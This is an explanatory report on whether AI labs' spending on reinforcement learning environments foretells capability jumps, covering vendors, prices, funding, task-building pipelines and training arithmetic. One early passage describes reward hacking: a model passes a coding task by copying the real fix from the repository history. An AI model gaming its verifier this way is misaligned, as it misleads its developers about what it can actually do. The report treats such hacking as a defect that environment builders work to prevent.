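# Spending on reinforcement learning environments as an early sign of jumps in AI capability

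## What is a training environment, and why might spending on one foretell a capability?

A reinforcement learning environment is software in which a language model practises a kind of work. It might be a copy of a shopping website, a spreadsheet program, or a folder of code with a bug in it. The model receives an instruction, acts and gets a score, and the company training the model uses the scores to adjust it. The leading AI labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now buy environments from outside firms as well as building their own. They pay for an environment before they train on it, and outsiders can measure the result only after the training. Someone who tracked the purchases might therefore be able to tell which abilities were about to improve.

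In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Its developers then show it examples of good answers and tune it to human ratings. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, described this as the stable recipe at the start of 2025. He wrote that during the year the labs added another major stage, in which models practise tasks that a program can check. In this stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the program scores the model's attempts, and the lab changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Karpathy attributed most of the year's progress to this stage. Models stayed about the same size, while RL runs got much longer.

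### One task from start to finish

Suppose a calendar program gave the wrong weekday for dates after 29 February, and a programmer fixed the bug and added a test that checks one of those dates. To turn this into a training task, a builder restores the code to its state before the fix but keeps the new test, which now fails. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how an automated pipeline called SWE-rebench screens such candidates. At least one test must fail before the original fix, every failing test must pass after it, and the tests that passed before must still pass. From 450,000 code changes on the hosting site GitHub, the pipeline produced 21,336 tasks.

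The environment here is the repository, the computer system it runs on, and the actions the model can take, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The task is the instruction (repair the weekday calculation) and a way to score the result. The verifier does the scoring, and here it is a program that runs the tests. People in the industry use these words loosely, and Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, found the line between "environment" and "task" fuzzy.

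The model lists the files, opens the one that computes weekdays, runs the tests to see the error, changes a line and runs the tests again. The complete attempt, up to the point where the model stops, is called a rollout. The verifier then runs the whole test suite on the resulting code and returns 1 if the broken test now passes and nothing else has broken, and 0 otherwise.

The training software then sends the model back to the same starting point, perhaps 64 times. The rollouts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. If three of them succeed, the pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, is a little under 5%. The software compares successes with failures and shifts the weights to make the choices in the successful rollouts more probable. Nobody has to tell the model which line of code was good. One task moves the weights very little, so labs use many tasks. According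 to Kourabi and Patel, the Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

If all 64 rollouts of a task fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. So a lab that chooses its environments well mostly buys tasks its models can already do occasionally.

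A model can also get a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, which is known as reward hacking. In the calendar example, the model might search the repository's history, find the real fix in a later version, and copy it. The tests would pass, but the model would only have had practice at looking up answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes many rounds of revision to achieve. The people who build environments therefore seem to disagree with Karpathy's review, which called the rewards in this kind of training "non-gameable".

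### From mathematics to office work

The practice began in 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Patel and Kourabi (2025) reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that o1 gained most in those two domains. A domain is a kind of work for which people build environments and measure capability. Mathematics needs almost no environment, since the verifier only has to compare the final answer with the right one. Code needs repositories and tests. People next built copies of websites, where a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and then environments for office work such as pivot tables, expense reports, customer records and financial models. For work without a single right answer, accountants, doctors or lawyers help write a rubric, a list of what a good result must contain, and another model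 can apply it as the verifier.

Karpathy (2026) said in a talk published in April 2026 (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*) that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, which a panel of models could judge. If so, what labs *could* train for is a weaker guide to which capabilities will improve than it used to be, and it matters more to know what they have chosen to train for.

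### Indicators, jumps and the chain between them

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the thing one wants to predict. Building permits are the usual example from economics. By law, a builder generally needs a permit before starting a house, so a rise in permits this spring points to more construction in the summer. The indicator is imperfect because some builders never use their permits, and it doesn't predict whether the houses will be any good.

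Environment spending would have to predict a capability jump, meaning a gain in one domain clearly larger than its earlier trend predicts. If scores on accounting tasks have risen by three points a quarter for two years, a fifteen-point rise next quarter would be a jump, but another three points would not, however high the score. The trend baseline is the forecast made by extending the earlier trend, without any information about spending. Spending is a useful indicator only if it gives a better forecast than this baseline, and it may not. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025) contains the objection that steadily improving environments are already part of the trend.

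There is still a decent argument for looking at inputs. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extending past scores is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do to a minimal standard. For tasks AI does very badly or not at all, Erdil thinks it is better to reason from factors such as the available data and the cost of getting a reward signal. One of Erdil's examples is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics and question answering, so nobody could have predicted them by extending the capabilities it lists.

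Erdil's argument is in slight tension with the pass-rate rule, because a lab cannot train by RL on a task its model never solves. But a model that succeeds on 3% of its attempts will score near zero on a benchmark (a public test of capability) that allows one attempt per question, while a lab running 64 rollouts can expect about two successes to train on. Cai makes a similar distinction in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. A task that a model always fails on a single try but solves 30% of the time when given 30 tries is a training target, while one it fails in all of 200 tries is only a benchmark. If environment spending foretells anything, it should be most informative about tasks that models solve occasionally, but too rarely to affect public scores much.

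The idea that spending on environments foretells a capability depends on a sequence of events. A lab chooses a domain, and its staff or an outside vendor builds environments for it. The lab then trains a model on them, the model's capability rises, and a benchmark records the rise. The lead time is the interval between the first public sign of the spending and the first public measurement of the jump.

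The link between spending and capability can fail in several ways. A lab that builds all its environments in-house leaves no purchase to observe. Purchased environments may be unusable; one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies on sale are too buggy. The lab may also use an environment for something other than RL, such as a private test or a source of worked examples for the model to imitate, and vendors often don't know how their environments are used.

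Benchmark scores can rise by more than the ability they are supposed to measure. Karpathy pointed out in the 2025 review that benchmarks are verifiable environments almost by construction, so a lab can build close imitations of one and train on those. Cai, who sells evaluations of training data and so has a stake in the issue, complains of vendors that publish a benchmark and then sell the data for doing well on it. Spending would still precede the higher score in such a case, but anyone who had noticed the new benchmark would have had the same warning without tracking spending.

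### Three separate claims

"Spending on environments predicts capability" bundles together three claims, and any of them could hold without the others:

1. Spending shows what labs are aiming at.
2. Domains where spending grows improve faster than other domains.
3. The spending is visible before any benchmark shows the gain.

The closest published statement on what spending reveals about a lab's aims comes from Kourabi and Patel, who call an understanding of data procurement critical to understanding lab strategy. They reason that every lab had access to much the same pretraining data, but each now picks its own environments. They report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites while developing ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user, and that Anthropic, long focused on code, was ramping up computer use and biology. Their reasoning is plausible, and OpenAI's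 purchases match its product about as well as one would hope. However, much of the account is their firm's belief about private contracts, and they mark it as such.

According to Cai, researchers at the labs often hold the budgets, disagree with one another even within a lab, and in many cases do not know what they want until a vendor persuades them. This fits Kourabi and Patel's description of Google DeepMind, where separate research teams drive the buying. A single purchase may therefore reflect one researcher's curiosity. Several labs buying for the same domain at about the same time would be much better evidence of an aim.

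Karpathy remarked in the 2025 review that models "spike" in capability in the vicinity of verifiable domains. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that domains with growing spending improve faster, though people are likely to cite it. He was describing how a model can be brilliant at one thing and inept at a closely related one at the same moment, whereas a jump is a change over time. He was also writing about verifiability, not spending. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier post in which Karpathy called verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI will learn and set three conditions for an environment: the model can start afresh, it can make many attempts, and some automatic process can reward each one. Plenty of work might meet those conditions without any lab training models to do it.

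By April 2026 Karpathy had added labs' interests to his explanation. He now attributed the pattern to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", and said that labs create more environments where the work is worth more money. (The published summary of the talk also contains a formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value, but a language model wrote that summary and the formula is not in the transcript.) This is much closer to a claim about spending, but Karpathy's best example is of a lab improving a capability it cared about without an environment. Models' chess play improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Karpathy attributes to OpenAI's decision to add many chess games to the pretraining data. A simple correlation between spending on environments and later capability would therefore reveal little about the cause. Labs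 that want a model to be good at accounting will probably buy accounting environments, collect accounting documents and build accounting products all at once, and any of these could produce the later gain.

The claim about visibility has the least support. Barber and Denain describe a market largely hidden from outsiders, and they list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons labs build environments in-house. They also cite the best-known figure in the field, from a September 2025 report in the technology news outlet The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Because that figure combines every domain, it suggested that Anthropic would do a lot more RL, but not what the model would get better at.

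### Has anyone tested it?

Apparently not. No published study seems to have set spending by domain beside later gains by domain, or to have proposed the comparison as a forecasting method. The closest attempt measures which work labs could train for. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, took the 17,951 work tasks in O\*NET, a database of American occupations, and had a language model judge how feasible it would be to build an RL environment for each. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of those scored, get zero. The model rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as how checkable the result is and how cheaply software can imitate the setting, and the index rescales the average of the eight ratings:

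index = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task with an average rating of 7 therefore scores about 67. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight on the more important tasks. Data entry keyers score highest at 76, payroll clerks score 75, and dishwashers score zero.

The index seems to measure something that older measures miss. Across all tasks, it correlates at 0.91 with a well-known 2024 measure of how far language models could speed up each occupation, but much of that agreement comes from both measures giving low scores to physical work. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks a computer could in principle do, the correlation fell to 0.38. Nobody has yet checked the index against the automation that followed, so we don't know whether it is right where the two measures disagree. The paper lists that check as a next step.

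The index also contains no information about spending. Power plant operators score high because their work has clear outcomes and their instruments give instant feedback, but a high score is not evidence that any lab has paid for a simulated control room. Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that their index identifies where RL can be used, while labour costs and capital investment determine when.

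## Who builds and buys environments, what do they cost, and which work do they cover?

A few AI labs buy most of the environments, and the sellers range from a nine-person startup to a data company that investors value at $20 billion. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups whose business was selling environments to labs. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

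Most of the public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026. They spoke to nine people on calls, got written answers from nine more, and had another four check what they had heard. The interviewees worked at environment startups, at the leading labs and at smaller, newer model developers. All are anonymous, and the startup founders among them have a commercial interest in the market. The study is therefore more reliable on prices, where several people gave similar figures, than on how fast demand will grow.

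### The sellers

The simplest product is a copy of a website. A startup hires developers overseas to rebuild the pages of, say, the food delivery service DoorDash, and the lab trains its model to order a meal on the copy. Other startups copy workplace programs such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. A lab can combine these, so that a model fixing code might get a message halfway through the task with a request for an extra feature.

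Fleet and Deeptune copy workplace programs. According to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026), Bespoke Labs simulates entire firms, with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs. HUD instead sells software that wraps an existing program, such as a browser or a game, so that a lab can run many practice copies at once.

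Some startups focus on one kind of work. Mechanize concentrates on software engineering. Halluminate sells only finance environments, and its chief executive, Jerry Wu, predicts that the whole market will specialise by industry (Shao 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). A newer company, Alterra Labs, builds environments for medicine. Its founder left medical school in the final year to start it (Shao 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*).

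The bigger sellers are data companies that used to supply labs mainly with human-labelled examples. Scale AI was one of the largest, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of the company, and Kourabi and Patel report that several labs stopped buying from it so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. Those labs gave up a major supplier to hide their plans, which is some of the better evidence that purchases reveal a lab's plans. Scale still sells data, and in February 2026 it wrote that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

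Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that such companies' main selling point is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire for it. Kourabi and Patel believe Surge's revenue was close to $1 billion a year by January 2026.

Mercor says its network has more than five million experts, who write tasks and rubrics. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which makes programs that those tasks can run in. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported that Foody, Mercor's chief executive, had personally invested in Deeptune three months earlier, mainly with an acquisition in mind. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June, up from $1 billion the year before. That figure covers every kind of data Mercor sells and appears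 to be gross, so a good part of it presumably goes to the experts.

Mercor's full customer list is unclear. In March 2026 hackers stole an estimated four terabytes of its data, including records of how Meta builds its RL training. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach. Foody told Lazarus that every frontier lab had since expanded its relationship with Mercor, and that all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla were customers. Meta is one of the seven, so Foody's account is hard to reconcile with Dina's.

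Labs also get environments without buying them from these companies. Prime Intellect runs an open collection, the Environments Hub, and pays bounties for new environments based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions, and AI research tasks such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Outsiders can inspect these environments, whereas most startups keep theirs closed and sell them under exclusive contracts.

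Makers of workplace software are also natural partners for AI labs because they know their own products best. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners probably help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the terms.

Labs also build many environments themselves. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building in-house saves the vendor's margin, and labs already have the expertise in some domains, especially AI research, which their own staff know as well as anyone. A lab could therefore train heavily on AI research while buying very few environments for it.

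### Funding in 2026

Investors funded environment companies throughout 2026, with the largest round in November. Fleet's figures in the table come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the talks, and the figures for the other rounds come from the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Company | Work covered | Deal | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Deeptune | Office software | $43 million; sold to Mercor in July for an undisclosed price | Lazarus |
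| By July 2026 | Fleet | Copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel | In talks for at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million | The Information |
| July 2026 | Bespoke Labs | Simulated firms, including their code | $40 million over two rounds | Dina |
| October 2026 | Halluminate | Finance | $30 million | Shao |
| October 2026 | Plato | Customer support, finance, accounting, HR, healthcare administration | $16 million | Stanciuc |
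| November 2026 | Alterra Labs | Medicine | $12.5 million | Shao |
| November 2026 | Mercor | Many professions | $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion | Foody |

Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation in October 2025. The amount is hard to interpret because some of it went to buying employees' shares, and the company has not disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Mercor promises to use the rest to build more environments, but also to sell to ordinary businesses that want to train models on their own work (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). An investor in the round told Riley that frontier labs had been the main buyers so far and that he expected this to change. If he is right, Mercor's revenue will become a worse guide to what the labs are buying.

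Vendors' revenue is a closer measure of what labs have spent than funding rounds, which reflect what investors expect labs to spend. Two of the startups have given revenue figures. Fleet's annualised revenue rose from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million by mid-2026, according to the person who spoke to The Information. Fleet calculates that figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it sold a little over $15 million of environments in those three months. Contracts are often worth seven figures a quarter, so a few large customers could account for all of it.

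Halluminate's revenue is a more useful figure because the company sells only finance environments and concentrates on frontier labs, so it is a rare public indication of what labs spend on a single domain. Wu told Shao that annualised revenue had passed the middle of the eight-figure range, so perhaps $50 million. Wu also said that four of the top five closed-source US labs are paying customers, which would suggest that they share an aim, though the seller is the only source for this claim.

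Wu also based the announced revenue figure on work that Halluminate had already delivered, so the labs had the environments before the public heard about the sales.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which buy environments, have invested their own money in Bespoke Labs and, according to Wu, in Halluminate. They may have invested because they know which environments labs need, but a researcher who owns part of a vendor also has a personal reason to favour it. A purchase made for that reason would be a weaker sign of the lab's priorities. There is no public evidence that any lab has made such a purchase.

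In October 2026 the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments from. This is a seller's planned spending on raw material, and it may have nothing to do with what labs spend, since labs may or may not want the resulting environments.

### What an environment costs

A lab pays about $20,000 for a copy of a website, according to Kourabi and Patel. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost far more; one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000. Tasks cost roughly $200 to $2,000 each. An especially complex software task might reach $20,000, but that is rare.

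In computer use, most of the money can easily go on tasks, because a single spreadsheet program might support hundreds of them. If a lab bought a copy of a website for $20,000 and 200 tasks at $500 each, the tasks would cost $100,000, five times as much as the website. Coding environments more often contain a single task, because setting up a repository is fairly cheap.

Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter. A researcher at one of the smaller developers had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, depending mostly on the number of tasks.

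Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, about what one would expect if a vendor could otherwise sell the same environment to four or five labs. A lab's spending on a domain could therefore quadruple with no increase in training material, just because the lab switched to exclusive deals to keep the material from its rivals.

Prices differ so much between domains that dollars are a poor measure of effort. OpenAI used hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent. If there were 300, they would have cost about $6 million, not counting tasks. That is a tiny sum for a leading lab, but the copies supported a major product. Labs also reuse website copies for later models, so spending can fall while training continues. Mathematics is an even more extreme case, since a lab could train on it intensively for very little money.

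Rising difficulty, however, pushes prices up. Wu estimates that the complexity of Halluminate's environments has to double every six to eight months, or grow roughly three- to fourfold a year, for them to stay useful for training as models improve. If costs rose in proportion, a lab would have to triple its budget for finance environments each year to keep buying the same number of useful tasks. Wu doesn't claim that costs rise this fast, and better tools may well make complexity cheaper. Still, some of the growth in spending probably pays for harder tasks rather than more of them.

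### Compared with computing budgets

The largest figure for a single lab is still from September 2025, when The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Companies don't always spend what they discuss, but at $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if Anthropic spent it on nothing else. By comparison, DeepSeek used fewer than 25,000 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

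Computing costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. Newer numbers for Anthropic come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025. EconoTimes gives no separate figure for data or environments, but even if Anthropic had spent the whole $1 billion in those six months, it would have come to only about a ninth of the computing bill.

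Anthropic's computing costs are also growing quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts computing and infrastructure at 48% of second-quarter revenue, or about $5.5 billion. That leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. The increase of about $2.1 billion from one quarter to the next is about twice what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments in a year. An earlier draft of the prospectus, leaked in September, showed plans for $518 billion of computing infrastructure over the next decade, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026).

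The gap is much narrower for a single task. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it uses in RL training, which is not much more than the price of an expensive task. Mechanize sells environments, and its estimate supports the case for paying more for good ones, since a poor task also wastes the computing spent on it. The totals differ much more because the computing budgets also cover pretraining and experiments, and Anthropic's bill includes serving its customers.

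Environments are a small part of what labs spend, but that spending can still indicate which skills will improve, because a set of accounting tasks is useful mainly for training a model on accounting. A lab can use the same chips to train a model on accounting or on chemistry, so you can tell almost nothing from a bigger computing bill about which will improve.

### Which work the environments cover

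The first environments covered mathematics and code. Mathematics may already have been shrinking by early 2026, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. A founder said that mathematics tasks were easy to create but did less than other tasks to improve a model's other abilities.

Coding environments are still in the highest demand, according to Kourabi and Patel. They believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups just to turn their private code into tasks. The tasks have also become more like a programmer's job. In early ones, a model had to repair code so that it passed some tests, as in the calendar example. Newer environments add the other programs a software engineer uses, such as an issue tracker and a code editor.

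Computer use came next, and then office work, which the industry calls enterprise workflows. Office work seems to have been the fastest-growing area in early 2026. One founder predicted that enterprise workflows would "explode this year" because labs look for work that is both valuable and measurable. The founder sells environments and so has an interest in predicting growth, but the later deals fit the prediction. Fleet, Deeptune and Plato all build environments that simulate office work, and Fleet's reported revenue grew about sixtyfold.

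Spending on a domain can grow quickly and still be small. Suppose labs' yearly spending on coding environments rose from $400 million to $600 million, while their spending on environments for office work rose from $10 million to $100 million. (These amounts are invented because nobody has published a breakdown by domain.) Office work would have grown tenfold and coding by only half, but coding would still have received more than twice as much of the new money. Growth is probably more useful than size for predicting a jump, because labs have bought coding environments heavily for years, and any steady improvement from that spending is already part of coding's trend.

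Finance, law, medicine and science are the most recent fields to be covered, though the order in which they were added is unclear. Kourabi and Patel described environments for tax work, medical records and chip design in January 2026, well before the specialist startups announced their funding that autumn. Finance now has the best public evidence. In August 2026 Halluminate published a benchmark of 88 tasks that imitate the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company, and the best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. Like some other vendors, Halluminate both tests models and sells environments for training them on the gaps it finds.

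Alterra covers medicine, and Plato covers healthcare administration. There is less evidence of companies building environments for law. Lawyers help write legal tasks for the data companies, but none of the funding rounds in the table went to a company that specializes in law. In science, a few companies are building physical laboratories so that they can base scores on real experiments.

Labs are also buying environments for fields other than office work and science. Kourabi and Patel report that spending on environments for photography, music and design had picked up by January 2026. Tasks in these fields have no obvious right answer, so labs don't seem to be limiting themselves to the work that is easiest to check.

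### How the buyers differ

Kourabi and Patel give the fullest account of the labs' buying habits, but it rests largely on their own belief and dates from January 2026. The market has changed a good deal since then.

They describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer that was often a new vendor's first customer. It offered exclusive contracts and sometimes advised vendors on building environments. They think it worked with more than a dozen environment companies and wanted many more to exist, so that competition would lower prices and investors would cover some of the cost. Managing so many suppliers is a burden, and they believe Anthropic required vendors in most domains to follow fixed technical standards. Because Anthropic was often the first customer, a startup that suddenly finds a buyer in a new domain may be an early sign of Anthropic's interest in that domain, but it may only mean that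 Anthropic wanted another supplier.

OpenAI reportedly bought from fewer vendors but spent more on data overall because it was pursuing more projects at once. It was also building its own team to recruit and manage experts so that it could stop paying vendors' margins. If that team has grown as planned, OpenAI's outside purchases could fall while its total effort rises. xAI hired its own tutors from the start.

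Google DeepMind's research teams bought environments mostly for coding and computer use, with a particular interest in machine learning tasks. Google has less need to buy environments that copy office software, since it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. It could seriously train Gemini on spreadsheets without buying anything from a vendor. Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics was a bigger obstacle to this than technology.

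Most Chinese labs were at an earlier stage. Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much computing for post-training, the stage that includes RL, as for pretraining. Kourabi and Patel believe Surge was selling to two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and report that Chinese investors were trying to set up cheaper local suppliers. Purchases from those suppliers would probably be even harder to see from abroad than American purchases.

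## How does a purchased environment become a capability, and how long does it take?

A purchased environment probably takes between two months and a year to improve a publicly available model. No lab seems to have published the dates for a real case, so this range comes from adding up the time each stage takes. The time needed to make the tasks varies most, because a program can produce tens of thousands of coding tasks in two weeks, while bankers and accountants may need months to write far fewer.

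### Making the tasks

The pipeline in *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) kept fewer than 5% of the 450,000 code changes it started with. Simple rules removed about two thirds by requiring each change to fix a reported problem, touch no more than 15 files, and add or alter a test, which left about 153,400 candidates. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in only 31% of the projects. Many candidates seem to have failed just because old software is hard to get running.

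*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), the next version of the pipeline, covers 20 programming languages. It started with 580,000 candidates that had already passed similar rules and kept 32,079, or 5.5%. It ran each candidate three times and dropped any whose test results changed between runs. It also required three language models to agree that the instructions were clear enough to follow.

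Even when the raw material is free, sorting it costs money. For *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 45,320 coding environments in about two weeks on 64 machines, for $891,000, or about $20 each. They then spent another $576,000, mostly to have a model attempt every task four times, and kept the roughly 9,000 environments whose tasks it solved once or twice. This brought the cost of each useful environment to about $163, not far below vendors' starting price of $200.

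Inventing bugs is much cheaper. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) got 128 projects running and then added bugs, for example by having a language model rewrite a function from its description or a simple program remove a loop. About half of the attempted bugs broke at least one test and so became tasks. The 50,137 tasks cost $1,360, under three cents each, and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

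Some kinds of invented bugs are better training material than others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on each kind separately, using the same number of solved tasks, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Undoing real fixes gave the best score, 9.2%, but rewritten functions and automatic edits came within a point. Bugs that a model had introduced on request gave only 5.7%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on SWE-smith's tasks produced a slightly worse model than training on a far smaller collection of real ones. The researchers were presenting their own large collection of real tasks, so they had a reason to look for this result. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a compromise, a model trained on real fixes in reverse so that it makes the mistakes programmers make.

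People are also automating the construction of environments outside ordinary coding. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes 1,118 simulated app environments that cost $302 in total, although about 17% failed the system's own checks. By comparison, a lab pays about $20,000 for a copy of one website. Once written, the generators in *Tev* (2026) need a median of 30 seconds of ordinary computing per environment. If cheap environments train models as well as expensive ones, spending will become a much worse indicator. Labs can also automate this work themselves. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Z.ai model, describes automatic pipelines for software and terminal tasks, along with an environment for making slides.

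Building environments for office work still depends heavily on experts. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Surge, describes a simulated customer support organisation with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. Experts wrote the rubrics, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The leading models of early 2026 passed fewer than 35% of the tasks. After one round of training, a model's pass rate on tasks it had not practised rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Surge sells environments, so it has an interest in this result, but the paper is some of the most direct public evidence that practising simulated office work improves the ability it targets.

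### What the model learns from its attempts

A common way to turn scores into changes in the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Patel and Kourabi expected the leading labs to keep using private versions of an older method, so the arithmetic there may differ. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group:

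A = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. In the calendar example, three of 64 rollouts succeeded, so the mean is about 0.047 and the standard deviation about 0.21. Each success gets an advantage of about 4.5 and each failure about −0.22. Training then makes the choices in the three successes much more likely and those in the 61 failures slightly less likely.

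If every rollout of a task gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. With pass-or-fail scoring, the variance of the reward (the square of the standard deviation) is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. *Prompt replay* (2026) proves that this variance limits how much a model can improve in one step, for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

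| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that 64 rollouts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 0.21 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

At a pass rate of 2%, 64 rollouts all fail with probability 0.98^64, or about 27%, which leaves a 73% chance of at least one success. The floor of 2–3% that practitioners gave Barber and Denain therefore makes sense for a lab that can run 64 or 128 rollouts per task. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 rollouts in most of its experiments, which gives only a 28% chance of at least one success at the same pass rate. A lab with more computing power can run more rollouts per task and so learn from harder tasks.

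The practitioner who suggested retiring a task at a pass rate of about 70% must have had a reason other than low variance, because the variance there is still 84% of its maximum. The lab would probably rather spend its computing on harder tasks. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a question only once its pass rate reached 90%, and this gave a better final score than keeping every question.

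Dividing by the standard deviation helps somewhat with hard tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it enlarges the advantages on tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails. The average size of an advantage at a 2% pass rate is about 8% of its size at a 50% pass rate without the division, and 28% with it.

Partial credit makes a bigger difference. Suppose the task is to build a financial model that meets ten criteria, and every rollout fails at least one. With pass-or-fail scoring, all the rewards are zero. If the lab rewards each criterion separately, one rollout might get 0.4 and another 0.7, and the AI model can learn from the difference. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), also from Surge, argues for rubrics because they give the training software information about which parts of a task went wrong. So a lab could benefit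 from buying office tasks that its models never complete, as long as the models sometimes get further than usual.

Labs may also deliberately include a few tasks with a pass rate of zero. One person told Barber and Denain that a good collection might have some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because practice on the easier ones can help a model learn to solve the hardest. But a task nobody has solved may be impossible, so a vendor might have a second expert try it without seeing the answer.

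### Purchases partly follow capability

Pass-or-fail training works only where a model already succeeds sometimes, which complicates any forecast from spending. Suppose general improvements raise the pass rate of a lab's models on insurance claims from zero to 3%. Insurance environments are now worth buying, so the lab buys some, and a year later the public sees a jump. The environments may have caused most of it, but the models were already improving and would probably have gained something anyway. To find out what the purchases added, you would want to compare insurance with work that had a similar pass rate but got no environments.

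A lab can see occasional successes that public benchmarks miss, so its decision to buy an environment may be the first outward sign that an unreleased model has started to succeed.

Experiments mostly support the idea that RL makes occasional successes more reliable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then measured how often each model solved a problem in a single attempt, and how often at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeded. After training, the models most often scored higher on one attempt and lower on 1,024, especially in mathematics. They had become better at problems they could already solve fairly often, but could no longer solve some that they had solved only rarely.

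There were exceptions. One model's single-attempt score on a planning puzzle it had found very hard rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its score over 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Across six benchmarks, about 13% of that model's solutions after training used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts at the same question before training. The original model might have used some of these approaches in a larger sample, so it is hard to tell whether RL produced any new ones.

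### A second use for successful attempts

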